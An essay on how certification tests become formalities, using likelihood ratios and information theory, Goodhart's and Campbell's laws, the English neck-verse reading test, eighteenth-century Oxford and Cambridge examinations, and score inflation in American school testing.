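# How certification tests lose their meaning and become formalities

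## What a certificate tells the people who rely on it

A certificate is a formal statement that a person, a product or an organisation has passed a test. Driving licences and university degrees are certificates, and so are credit ratings, restaurant hygiene grades and the reports that auditors sign. They exist because the quality that matters, such as whether a surgeon can operate or whether a car's brakes will hold, is hard to see when somebody has to decide. A test measures a proxy that is easier to observe, and the certificate records the result. Over the years, some tests become formalities. They stop separating those who have the quality from those who lack it, and nearly everyone passes, yet employers, courts and regulators still ask for the certificate.

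Certification involves a candidate who takes a test, an examiner who gives it and decides the result, and a relying party who acts on the certificate without seeing the test. The examiner may be a judge, a teacher, an inspector or an audit firm, and the relying party may be an employer or a customer. The candidate has the hidden quality to some degree and gives a performance on the day. The examiner scores that performance, compares the score with a pass mark and issues a certificate. The relying party then hires, buys or licenses based on the certificate. This process loses information. With a pass mark of 50, scores of 51 and 98 earn the same certificate, and an employer who sees it usually doesn't know whether the questions were fresh or the examiner was attentive.

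### How a pass changes the odds

A relying party has some opinion of the candidates before seeing any certificate. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 80% of applicants are competent, there are four competent applicants for each one who is not, so the odds are 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

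odds after a pass = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of competent candidates who pass, divided by the share of incompetent candidates who pass. Doctors use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is competent by this ratio, so a ratio of 10 raises them a great deal and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a licence and 800 of them are competent. A decent test passes 95% of the competent applicants (760 people) and 20% of the rest (40 people). The examiner therefore issues 800 licences, and 95% of the people who hold one are competent. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 4.75 (95/20) gives the same result, odds of 19 to 1.

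Now suppose the questions leak. Candidates can memorise the answers, much as prisoners in England once memorised the "neck verse", the Bible passage that courts used as a reading test. As a result, 99% of competent candidates and 90% of the others pass.

| | Fresh questions | Leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants who pass (of 800) | 760 | 792 |
| Other applicants who pass (of 200) | 40 | 180 |
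| Pass rate | 80% | 97.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.75 | 1.1 |
| Competent share of licence holders | 95% | 81.5% |

An employer who ignored the licence and chose applicants at random would get a competent person 80% of the time. Requiring the licence now raises that to 81.5%.

A fail loses less of its meaning than a pass does. With fresh questions, 200 people fail, and 160 of them (80%) are not competent. After the leak, only 28 fail, and 20 of them (about 71%) are not competent. The test still screens out a few very weak candidates. But an employer who asks for the licence never meets the people who failed, and wants to know how likely someone who passed is to be competent.

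The share of certificate holders who are competent is also, by itself, a poor measure of the test, because it depends on who applied. If a weaker group of applicants, half of them competent, takes the fresh test, the odds that someone who passes is competent are 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. The leaked test gives nearly the same figure with the stronger group. The likelihood ratio distinguishes the two cases, since the fresh test raised the share from 50% to 83% and the leaked test barely changed it.

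### The ceiling on a pass/fail result

Information theory gives another way to describe the loss. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) starts with the surprise of a single event. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, so heads on a fair coin has 1 bit and a certain event has 0. Entropy (H) is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, and it measures uncertainty. The mutual information between a disease and a test result is the average amount by which the result reduces uncertainty about the disease. The mathematics is the same if competence replaces disease.

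Mutual information is symmetric: on average, the result reduces uncertainty about competence by exactly as much as competence reduces uncertainty about the result. A ceiling follows. With Q for the quality and R for the result,

I(Q;R) = H(R) − H(R|Q) ≤ H(R)

because the remaining uncertainty H(R|Q) cannot fall below zero. However good the test, its result cannot convey more information on average than there was uncertainty about the result beforehand. For a pass/fail test with pass rate *p* the ceiling is

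H(R) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

That comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.72 bits at 80% and only 0.08 bits at 99%.

Real tests make mistakes, so they provide less information than the ceiling allows. In the licence example, the employer starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether an applicant is competent. The fresh test removes about 0.35 bits, a little under half, while the leaked test removes less than 0.03. The leaked test's ceiling, at a pass rate of 97.2%, is 0.18 bits, so the high pass rate explains only part of the loss. The rest occurs because incompetent applicants pass nearly as often as competent ones.

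Bits are an average, though, and don't reflect what is at stake. Benish points out that the death of a patient who had an even chance of survival carries the same information as a coin toss. If 1% of a city's lifts have a failing cable, and inspectors catch every bad cable and pass every sound one, their pass rate is 99% and their results average 0.08 bits. Yet the inspection is perfect, and passengers would want to keep it. A pass rate close to 100% means that the result will seldom surprise anyone, but it doesn't show that the test is a formality.

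### Why nearly everyone might pass

A high pass rate can have at least three causes. Candidates may have prepared because the test exists, like learner drivers who practise parking for months before their test. Weak candidates may not apply because the fee is high or failing is embarrassing. Or the test may no longer separate good candidates from bad.

If candidates prepare for a driving test, they become better drivers before they take it, so abolishing it would probably mean worse drivers. If the test instead deters weak candidates, it doesn't improve anyone, but those candidates would come back if it were abolished. The people who rely on the certificate could drop the requirement and lose almost nothing only if the test has neither effect.

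The pass rate cannot settle which case applies. It depends on three quantities, namely the competent share of applicants (*s*), the share of competent applicants who pass (*a*) and the share of the others who pass (*b*):

pass rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Pass rates alone cannot show which of two tests is better, because each rate depends on the share of applicants who are competent, the share of competent applicants who pass, and the share of the others who pass. The leaked test had a pass rate of 97.2% with 800 competent applicants in 1,000. A sound test, which 99% of competent applicants and 20% of the others pass, has the same pass rate if about 977 applicants in 1,000 are competent. Among those who pass, 99.5% are competent with the sound test, compared with 81.5% with the leaked one.

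One way to tell a sound test from a leaked one is to give a second test with new questions. Suppose an examiner writes a new paper to the original standard, so that 95% of competent people and 20% of others pass, and gives it to everyone who already holds a licence. About 95% of the holders from the sound test would pass again, but only 81% of those from the leaked one. This works only if the new paper does not share the old one's weakness. In Benish's terms, the gain from a second test is the information it adds once the first result is known, and a second paper drawn from the same leaked questions would add very little.

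Unannounced checks address a different weakness, which is that owners can clean up before a scheduled inspection. An inspector who arrives without notice sees the kitchen or factory on an ordinary day. This method works better for checking conduct and equipment than for testing knowledge.

Later outcomes, such as accidents, complaints or errors on the job, come closest to the quality that the relying party cares about, but they arrive slowly and depend heavily on chance. A single licensed surgeon who turns out to be dangerous proves little about the licence, since even the fresh test in the example passed 40 people who should have failed. Benish gives a medical parallel in which a screening test raises a patient's probability of cancer from 5% to 30%, and a more definitive test then lowers it to 1%. Screening moved the estimate the wrong way for this patient, but it was not a mistake, because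 the patient did belong to a group in which 30% have cancer. A certificate should therefore be judged by how often its holders turn out badly compared with people who do not hold it. If the law bars everyone else from the work, that comparison is impossible, but the examiner can still check whether holders with high scores do better than those who barely passed.

A second test and results in later life can't distinguish candidates who improved by preparing from those who were good all along, because both groups do well on both. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the same people before they start to prepare, or find out who decided not to apply.

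### Spence, Campbell and Goodhart

Three ideas from the 1970s come up whenever people discuss tests that have gone hollow. They overlap less than their fame suggests.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn anything from a credential that candidates choose to acquire. In his numerical example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't change what either group produces, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive only *y*/2, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that workers with at least *y*\* units of education produce 2 and that the rest produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive won't do it if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive will if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between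 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the new hires' performance confirms the employer's belief. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the cost to the more productive workers without improving the sorting.

A credential can't separate competent from incompetent people if it costs both groups the same, and leaked questions push a test towards that point by making it nearly as easy for the incompetent to pass as for the competent. The requirement can survive even then. Suppose an employer assumes that anyone without the education is worth 1 and anyone with it is an average worker. If a fifth of workers are of the less productive kind, the average is 1.8, and everyone will get the education as long as it costs them less than 0.8, the pay they would lose by going without it. Since no one applies without it, the employer never sees evidence against the assumption. Spence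 concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information", which is a fair description of a formality. He also noted that education that is very productive for its cost may stop working as a signal because everybody gets it, as with the well-prepared candidates discussed earlier.

The model explains how a certificate can be useful even if earning it teaches nothing, and why a useless one can persist. It does not explain how the difference in cost shrinks over time. It also has no examiner, because the employer observes the level of education directly and without error.

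Campbell, a psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, proposed in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. When superiors judged police by this rate, officers could leave complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the pressure to raise the rate distorted sentencing as well as the statistics. Campbell also saw that school achievement tests were open to this kind of corruption. The result there is usually called score inflation,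 a rise in scores larger than the rise in ability.

Campbell's statement gives a reason to expect trouble where a certificate is worth a lot. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal and that he was speaking mainly about the United States. The statement gives no rate at which tests lose their meaning, and it doesn't address tests that become outdated when nobody stands to gain from it.

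Goodhart's law began as a half-joking footnote about monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to show that the amount of money in the British economy had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new rules, under which banks competed hard for deposits. The relation for a narrower measure of money held up, and he noticed that in other countries too, the relation that failed worst was usually the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) states the law as the claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse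 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele adds that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, from 1997. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that she was writing about examination performance. Applied to certificates, the law is a warning about validation. An examiner may find that test scores track ability very closely in a trial where nothing depends on the result, but that finding may not hold once a licence depends on it.

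Goodhart's law is too sweeping as a prediction, because a learner driver who aims at the test may well become a better driver. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, describe attempts to formally separate the cases in which pursuing a proxy serves the real goal from those in which it does harm. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, focus on costs, as Spence did. They model people who alter the facts that a statistical formula uses to make predictions about them, and show that for some kinds of cost the designer can allow for the manipulation in advance and still predict accurately. However, the designer has to know what manipulation costs, and that can change suddenly, for example when a question paper leaks.

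## Fixed questions in the English reading test and the old Oxford degree examinations

The neck verse was part of a privilege called benefit of clergy. From about 1164, a priest or monk charged with a felony in an English royal court could ask to be tried in the church courts, which rarely, if ever, put anyone to death. The royal court therefore had to establish whether the defendant really was a priest. He had been ordained years before, often in another town, so the judge had to rely on what he could observe on the day.

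Courts first looked at a priest's appearance. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *Escape the Noose* (2010), he was supposed to arrive in clerical dress and with a tonsure, the shaved crown of a cleric, but many courts found this insufficient and added a reading test. Skousen's *Have Mercy upon Me O Lord* (2013), a history of the privilege, reports that some jurors wanted to see ordination papers, while others took the word of the local church authorities. A priest convicted of theft in 1327 produced his papers and remarked that a layman in his place would now hang. But papers could go missing and anyone could put on a gown, while a clerk (the old word for a clergyman) always had his learning with him.

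Historians usually date the reading requirement to a statute of 1351, under Edward III. Skousen disputes this because the statute does not explicitly mention literacy. A statute of 1315 comes closer because it allowed clergymen "without sufficient learning" to go back before the king's judges, but it doesn't mention reading either. She concludes that the test grew out of custom. If so, no law fixed the passage or the standard, and the people who ran each court decided both.

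The lawyer William Staunford described the procedure in 1555. The prisoner took a Bible and read out a passage that the court had chosen. If the reading was doubtful, local custom determined whether the judge or the Ordinary, the bishop's representative, made the final decision. At Newgate, the London prison, the Ordinary announced a pass with the words "Legit ut clericus" ("he reads like a clerk"), according to From Old Books' *Neck-verse (Psalm li. 1)*. In theory the court could choose any passage, but in the late fourteenth century courts commonly used a verse from Psalm 15, and later they settled on the opening of Psalm 51, "Have mercy upon me, O God", in Latin or in English.

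### What reading stood for

Reading was a good proxy for ordination while hardly anyone outside the clergy could read. Suppose every priest could read and 2% of laymen could. A priest would then be 50 times as likely as a layman to pass the test. If 30% of laymen learned to read, a priest would be only 3.3 times as likely to pass, even if the judge was strict, the passage was new each time, and nobody gamed the test. These percentages are illustrative, but lay literacy did rise.

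Parliament responded in 1489 by treating readers and priests differently. A man who could read but had no papers to prove his ordination still escaped the gallows, but only once. A court officer checked his hand for an earlier scar, then burnt a letter into the base of his left thumb, T for theft or M for manslaughter.

Over the next century the privilege lost its connection with the priesthood. By 1536 it had become a form of royal mercy that laymen could ask for. From 1547 peers could claim it even if they could not read. From 1576 prisoners made the plea after conviction, to reduce the sentence, so cases no longer moved to a church court. A man who passed the reading test was branded on the thumb and released, in some cases after up to a year in prison. The playwright Ben Jonson saved his life this way in 1598, after killing an actor in a duel. By then the law had made literacy itself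 the qualification, so a pass was no longer evidence of ordination, nor was it meant to be.

### How many people failed

Even a prisoner who couldn't read could learn one known verse by heart, and prisoners did so often enough for playwrights to joke about it. In a play printed in 1636, Philip Massinger has one character say that another looks as if he were "conning his neck-verse". Officers who doubted a prisoner could simply open the Bible at a different page or hand it to him upside down. Skousen reports that some did, but the failure rates suggest that most courts seldom made such checks.

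By Skousen's figures, prisoners attempted the plea, successfully or not, in 47% of felony cases at the height of the practice in the seventeenth century. Popular accounts say that Elizabethan courts allowed clergy to more than 90% of eligible offenders, but this claim seems to rest on figures from a single county. In a lecture at Yale, Wrightson (2009) said that the courts of Elizabethan Essex let 790 people try to read and that only nine failed, a pass rate of 98.9%. He also said that in some years as few as 6% of convicted sheep-stealers, whose crime was eligible, were sentenced to death. The 90% figure therefore looks right for Essex, but it may be too high for the whole country, or for the last years of the reign, when Wrightson thinks courts grew harsher and allowed clergy less often.

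The judge Robert Clarke began hearing cases in Hertfordshire in 1590. By Skousen's count, 39 convicts passed the reading test under him and 12 failed and were hanged, a failure rate of 24%. At the Essex rate, 51 readings would produce less than one failure. Nobody failed in the four Hertfordshire sessions just before and after Clarke's service.

Wrightson argues that literacy was too low for most of the Essex felons to have really been reading, but he doesn't give a literacy rate. J. March, a critic of the system whom Skousen cites at second hand, claimed in 1652 that without the court's favour "not one in twenty could save their lives by reading", but he was arguing a case and presumably had not counted. The table therefore applies the pass-rate formula given earlier to several possible literacy rates. It assumes that everyone who could read passed. If some readers failed, more non-readers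 must have passed and the likelihood ratios would be lower, so these are the highest values the records allow.

| Share of claimants who could read | Essex: non-readers who passed | Essex: likelihood ratio | Clarke: non-readers who passed | Clarke: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.8% | 1.01 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 97.7% | 1.02 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 95.4% | 1.05 | 6% | 17 |

In Essex the test was a formality at any of these rates, because nine failures are too few to have screened out a large group of non-readers. The missing literacy estimate matters a great deal for Clarke, however. If only one claimant in twenty could read, he passed three-quarters of those who couldn't. If three in four could read, he caught nearly everyone who couldn't, and his court ran a good literacy test under the same law and, as far as anyone knows, with the same psalm.

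Skousen cautions that no comment by Clarke survives to show that he meant to raise the standard in Hertfordshire. She also notes that clerks usually recorded a reading only when the prisoner failed, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in strictness. Her counts need some caution too. She writes that only two men failed in the thirty years that followed, both in 1623, but elsewhere she describes a Hertfordshire thief, Jeremy Gladman, who failed in 1616, and her notes list further failures in Sussex. Even so, the jump from no failures to 12 is large, and it coincides with Clarke's time on the circuit.

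### The verse and the judge

Prisoners who could not read could pass because they had memorized the verse or because the judge was lenient. These causes are hard to tell apart in the records, since a judge who wanted to spare a prisoner could ignore that he was reciting from memory. In some cases, though, only one of them can explain the pass.

Much of the leniency did not depend on prisoners memorizing the text. According to the historian J. S. Cockburn, whose work on the assize records Skousen uses, judges helped prisoners through the reading and tolerated prompting. A man acquitted by a London jury in 1674 said he would have needed a prompter "to have made a good cleark of him". Women gained a limited form of the privilege in 1624 and equal rights to it in 1691, and if a 1677 dictionary is right, they did not have to read at all. By the later seventeenth century, even prisoners who failed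 the test might escape execution. When John Butler could not read the text at the Old Bailey in 1683, he begged for mercy and the court listed him for transportation to the colonies.

Juries also spared people without using the reading test. Stealing goods worth more than a shilling, about a day's wage for a London labourer, carried the death penalty. Wrightson reports that juries in Elizabethan Essex lowered the stated value of the stolen goods in a fifth of property cases. In 1600 a Hertfordshire jury tried John Tidswell for killing a man who had attacked him, and found that "John Noke killed him". Noke was fictitious, and juries in several counties blamed him, or somebody with a similar name, for deaths they did not want to punish.

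It is harder to find cases where a defendant prepared for the test and the court was not lenient. In 1676 a man reputed to have seventeen wives practised before his trial for bigamy and then read as well as any graduate. A reporter in the courtroom complained that he should not have had the privilege, so the man doesn't seem to have benefited from general sympathy. It isn't clear whether he had memorised the verse or learned to read. If he had learned to read, he had the skill the test measured. The reporter's real objection would then be that literacy has no bearing on whether a bigamist deserves mercy, and using a different passage would not have resolved it.

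With a lenient judge, the choice of passage makes almost no difference, because nearly everyone passes whatever it is. It matters a lot with a strict judge, because a prisoner who can't read can pass on a fixed verse with a friend's coaching, but not on a fresh one. The neck verse therefore explains how an illiterate prisoner could get past a judge who was strict or not paying attention. It doesn't explain why 781 out of 790 people passed in Essex, where the judges could have chosen another passage at any time, or why failures appeared when Clarke arrived. Clarke may have changed the passage, but that would also have been the examiner's decision. Leniency was probably the main reason the test lost its meaning, and the fixed verse made that leniency easy to disguise.

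Judges still used the test to sort prisoners, but by their opinion of the prisoner rather than by literacy. Skousen suggests that a judge might find that a dangerous man read badly and that a sympathetic one read well enough. The two men who failed in 1623 were accused of a shooting and of stealing horses, crimes for which the law did not allow benefit of clergy anyway. A pass was very little evidence of literacy, but for anyone who knew how the courts worked, it was some evidence of what the judge thought of the prisoner. This discretion is one reason why such tests survive.

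Parliament ended the reading test in 1706, in a clause stating that "by experience" it was "found to be of no Use". Virginia dropped it in 1732, according to Colonial Williamsburg. Benefit of clergy lasted until 1827. After 1706 any first offender could receive it without reading, as long as the crime was eligible, but Parliament kept adding to the list of crimes that were not. Who might hang now depended on the offence, which was harsher in many cases but at least was not presented as a measure of the offender.

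### Oxford's exercises and its witnesses

In the eighteenth century, Oxford awarded degrees under rules that Archbishop Laud had drawn up in the 1630s. Candidates had to take part in disputations (formal debates in Latin on a stated thesis), give six solemn lectures for the Bachelor of Arts degree, and sit an examination. Brodrick (1900), in *A History of the University of Oxford*, writes that the disputations had become almost obsolete and that the examinations had fallen into "scandalous abuse". The six lectures had become "wall lectures", which the candidate read in an empty room.

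The neck verse had a counterpart at Oxford. Wordsworth's *Scholae Academicae*, a Victorian account of university studies, mentions that one college kept a set of traditional theses for common use in the Divinity Schools, the rooms where candidates for theology degrees disputed. Each word had its syllable lengths marked, so a man with little Latin could read a thesis aloud with the correct pronunciation even if he could never have composed it and perhaps did not follow it. This evidence comes from a footnote about one college and one subject, so it shows that set texts existed but not how many candidates relied on them.

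The university was also willing to excuse candidates from requirements. Wells (1906), in *The Oxford Degree Ceremony*, translates the petition that a university officer read out for each candidate, in which the candidate claimed to have completed all the requirements of the statutes "except so far as he has been excused". The formula goes back at least to the sixteenth century. An older version stated more precisely what the candidate had done. A bishop or patron who met an Oxford graduate could not tell from the degree which exercises he had performed and which the university had let him skip.

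It is harder to tell at Oxford than in Hertfordshire how much of the fault lay with the questions and how much with the examiners, because there are no counts of passes and failures under different examiners, and the same candidate could have benefited from both the marked theses and the excused requirements. The wall lectures are a clearer case, since no examiner was in the room for a set text to deceive.

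Several well-known men left unflattering accounts. Brodrick reports that Lord Eldon, later Lord Chancellor, described the degree examination of his own time as merely nominal. Eldon had taken the examination himself, but this is one man's recollection of one occasion, and a successful lawyer's story about how little his university asked of him is the kind that tends to be exaggerated in retelling. The historian Edward Gibbon went further and said that public exercises and examinations were "totally unknown". He spent only fourteen months at Magdalen College, in 1752–53, and left before he was 17 without a degree, so he can have had little direct knowledge of the final examination. Brodrick adds that Gibbon belonged to a class of wealthy students who were more or less expected to be idle. The schoolmaster and essayist Vicesimus Knox was another critic. Wordsworth refers to a 1790 reply to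 Knox's "misstatements", in that instance about whether undergraduates could use the libraries.

None of these witnesses would be enough alone, but they agree with one another and with the wall lectures, and the university eventually replaced the system. The public may have lost confidence in an Oxford education before then. Oxford often admitted more than 300 students a year in the early eighteenth century, but it never reached 300 between 1726 and 1810, and around 1760 it often admitted fewer than 200. Brodrick takes this decline as a sign of lost confidence, although the cost of living in Oxford, or a change in which families wanted a degree, could also have caused it.

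Some Oxford colleges required serious study even though the degree examinations were a formality. Lincoln College held disputations six times a week when John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, became a fellow there in 1726. Hertford College's statutes of 1747 required undergraduates to write a composition or translation every week. Elections to fellowships, the paid positions in a college, could also be demanding. At Merton, early in the century, candidates faced two days of questions on Homer, Xenophon, Lucian, Tacitus and Horace and also wrote an essay. Brodrick considered the All Souls examination a real test of merit, even though favouritism sometimes decided the result.

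The same university, and in some cases probably the same men, ran serious examinations for fellowships and empty ones for degrees. A likely reason is that fellows had to live with the outcome when they elected a colleague. They would dine with him for years and had only a few places to give, so they were both the examiners and the people relying on the result. Degree examiners sent the candidate off to a parish or a profession, where somebody else would find out what he knew. Those who received the candidates sometimes tested them again. In 1726 the antiquary Thomas Hearne heard that the church had refused 15 men for insufficient learning at a single ordination in Oxford.

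### Ranking at Cambridge and the Oxford statute of 1800

Cambridge also held disputations, and they still tested students to some extent at the end of the century. Wordsworth prints notes on disputations held there between 1772 and 1792. Many of the topics were sections of Newton's *Principia*, and others came from Locke or the contemporary moral philosopher William Paley. Students argued about duelling, the slave trade and whether matter can think. Topics recurred (the same section of Newton appears in 1784 and in 1792), so a student could prepare. But he had to defend his thesis against opponents, and a prepared speech is less useful against objections that the speaker has not seen. In at least one case, the moderator (the university official in charge) picked the opponents.

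Alongside the disputations, Cambridge developed a competitive examination, mainly in mathematics, held in its ceremonial hall, the Senate House. The examination ranked successful candidates from the "wranglers" at the top, through the senior and junior optimes, to the "wooden spoon", the last man on the list. Wordsworth gives the later ranks of the men who disputed in 1791 and 1792, which run from second wrangler to wooden spoon. These men had all performed the same kind of exercise, so someone who knew only that a man had disputed could not have told whether he would come second in his year or last.

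Part of the advantage is that a result can convey more information. A pass/fail result conveys at most 1 bit, three classes of equal size at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a full order of merit for 64 candidates at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits.

Ranking also makes it harder for examiners to be lenient. Passing a weak candidate in a pass/fail test harms none of the other candidates, but moving a friend up an order of merit moves someone else down, and that person has a reason to complain. Memorised answers also become less useful, because if every candidate has learned the same ones, the order depends on the remaining questions.

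Brodrick says that Cambridge outdistanced Oxford in learning during the century and developed the modern examination system earlier. He also credits the influence of Newton and the classical scholar Richard Bentley, so the examination was not the only difference between the two universities. Classics and moral philosophy were subsidiary studies at Cambridge, and a wrangler's place on the list mostly measured his mathematics, whatever career he went on to.

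Oxford was slow to follow. Its governing assembly passed only eight statutes between 1636 and 1759, and in 1759 two of its officers argued that the university could not repeal Laud's rules without the Crown's consent. The university overruled them but did not adopt a new examination statute until 1800. Brodrick says the poor state of its studies had made the statute necessary. Oxford began dividing successful candidates into classes during the wars with Napoleon, and Brodrick credits the classes with giving students a new reason to work.

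The reform did not immediately satisfy critics. In 1805 the writer Sydney Smith attacked Oxford's studies in the *Edinburgh Review*, and Edward Copleston of Oriel College, a leading reformer, defended them. A century later Wells wrote that the degree depended mainly on the examiners' verdicts. Officers at the ceremony still read out the old petition, including the words about anything the university had excused.

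## Coaching and inflated scores in school tests

The neck verse was a reading test with a single question that everyone knew. A school mathematics test has dozens of questions, but they can't cover everything taught in a year, so the examiner picks some topics and uses the score on those to estimate how well pupils know the rest. The estimate is sound when the questions are a fair sample of what pupils were supposed to learn, but it will be too high if pupils learn only the sampled topics.

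Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and a test asks one question on each of 20. If the examiner draws the 20 at random every year, a class that knows 50 topics will score 50% on average, give or take about 10 points depending on luck. If the examiner always uses the same 20 topics and the teacher notices, a class can learn only those, a fifth of the syllabus, and score 100%, the same as a class that knows all 100.

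Few teachers would go that far. Teachers are more likely to keep teaching the whole syllabus but shift time towards the topics that come up in the test.

| What the class learns | Topics known (of 100) | Score on the usual 20 | Average score on 20 fresh topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tested and half the untested topics | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 tested topics and 30 others | 50 | 100% | 50% |
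| All 20 tested topics and 40 others | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Only the 20 tested topics | 20 | 100% | 20% |

A class that moves from the first row to the third has learned ten more topics, so its knowledge has risen by 10 points. But its score has risen by 50, so the other 40 points are score inflation, even though nobody has cheated and the marking is strict.

An answer key decides the score on a multiple-choice test, so there is little room for the leniency of the Essex judges, and the effect of familiar questions is easier to see.

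### Every state above average

Cannell (1987), in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, investigated a puzzling result from West Virginia, where he was a physician. The state's third-graders were at the 65th percentile on a national test, yet West Virginia had the second-lowest income per head in the country and the third-lowest college entrance scores. He asked which state was below average if West Virginia was above it. According to Education Week (1987), he spent $11,000 of his own money to find out.

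Cannell wrote to all 50 states and telephoned the largest districts in states without a common test. All 32 states with a statewide programme reported elementary scores above the national norm, as did 82% of the districts for which he had results (2,857 of 3,503). The missing districts were mostly in richer states, so he estimated that the true share was over 90%. As a check, he surveyed 20 randomly chosen districts in Michigan, a state close to the average on most measures, and 19 were above the norm. Some margins were thin. Mississippi's three tested grades averaged 50.1 against a norm of 50, and two of the three were below it. The pattern became known as the "Lake Wobegon effect", after Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average.

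Most pupils can score above the 50th percentile because a test's publisher compares them with a sample of pupils who took the test earlier, the norm group. The 50th percentile is the middle of that group. Most publishers set new norms only every eight to ten years. If schools had improved in the meantime, most pupils could honestly beat the old norm, and Education Week (1988) reported that publishers gave this explanation.

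Cannell's best evidence against that reply came from tests with new norms. The publisher of the Metropolitan Achievement Test set new norms in 1984–85, and Arkansas and Oklahoma, neither of them known for strong schools, scored around the 60th percentile the next year. Pupils can hardly have improved that much in a year. Cannell suspected that the norm groups were weak because they had no special preparation and included more special-education pupils than the states later tested. Comparison with a weak norm group would inflate scores from the test's first use, even without coaching.

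Cannell separately blamed the reuse of questions for the fact that scores also rose year after year. Every state that gave a commercial test with unchanged questions reported higher elementary scores that year. California and Maine, which spread many versions of a test across pupils, and Wisconsin, which tested a sample of children in different schools each year, reported no improvement, but three states in one year are weak evidence. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old test with a newer edition in 1986, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points, but the newer edition also had newer norms, which could also have lowered scores. West Virginia and Arkansas changed tests without any such fall, and Cannell suggested that the publishers had made the new editions easier. He may have been right, since he found simpler reading passages in two of them. However, if a fall is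 taken as evidence of coaching and the absence of a fall as evidence of an easier test, then a change of test can't count against his theory unless somebody measures the tests' difficulty separately.

Two years later, a second report from Cannell's group accused educators of helping pupils cheat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*. Weak norms, coaching and cheating all produce high scores, and separating them required testing the pupils again because a survey of scores could not do it.

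### Retesting pupils on an abandoned test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had changed tests. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and a competitor's from 1987. It published each school's results, and people there regarded the stakes as high. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

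The scores are in grade equivalents. A typical American third-grader scores 3.7 in spring, and each 0.1 is worth one month of the school year. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | not in use |
| 1987 | not in use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 (researchers' retest) | 4.3 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered over three years, which would normally be taken for progress. Meanwhile, the schools' scores on the old test fell by four months. The new test's norms were seven years more recent, and when the researchers converted the 1990 retest on the old test to comparable norms, the result was 3.7, six months below the new test. The median school had therefore scored 3.7 on the new test in 1987, when it was unfamiliar, and the same on the old test in 1990, after it had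 become unfamiliar. The two scales don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that the pupils' general level in mathematics barely changed while the published scores rose by six months.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the district's new test and the 51st on the old one. In vocabulary, the figures were the 48th and 35th. The gap in reading was much smaller, with the median pupil at the 42nd and 38th percentiles, and there was no difference in grade equivalents. Scores on the new reading test had hardly recovered since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

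To check whether pupils made less effort on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the official test a few weeks after the original, with different questions but the same design. Less effort should have lowered scores on this form too, but they stayed within one month, or two percentile points, of the official results. Koretz and colleagues acknowledged that recent practice could have hidden some loss of effort, but practice would have had to offset that loss almost exactly in all three subjects.

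Since scores held up on the parallel form, which had new questions, the pupils had probably not memorised particular answers. They had learned something that worked on any version of this test but not on a competing test. An examiner who changes the questions every year but keeps the design could therefore retest the pupils and find nothing wrong.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the district's but used open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Such questions are harder for anyone, so the researchers first calibrated the test on pupils in two other districts. The district's pupils still scored 7 months lower in mathematics and 3 months lower in reading than on the district's test. A change in intake can't explain the results either, because the ethnic mix of the average school had hardly changed in four years.

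Score inflation varied widely between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower. Five others did slightly better on the old test. A parent who chose a school by its published scores could have picked the one that coached hardest.

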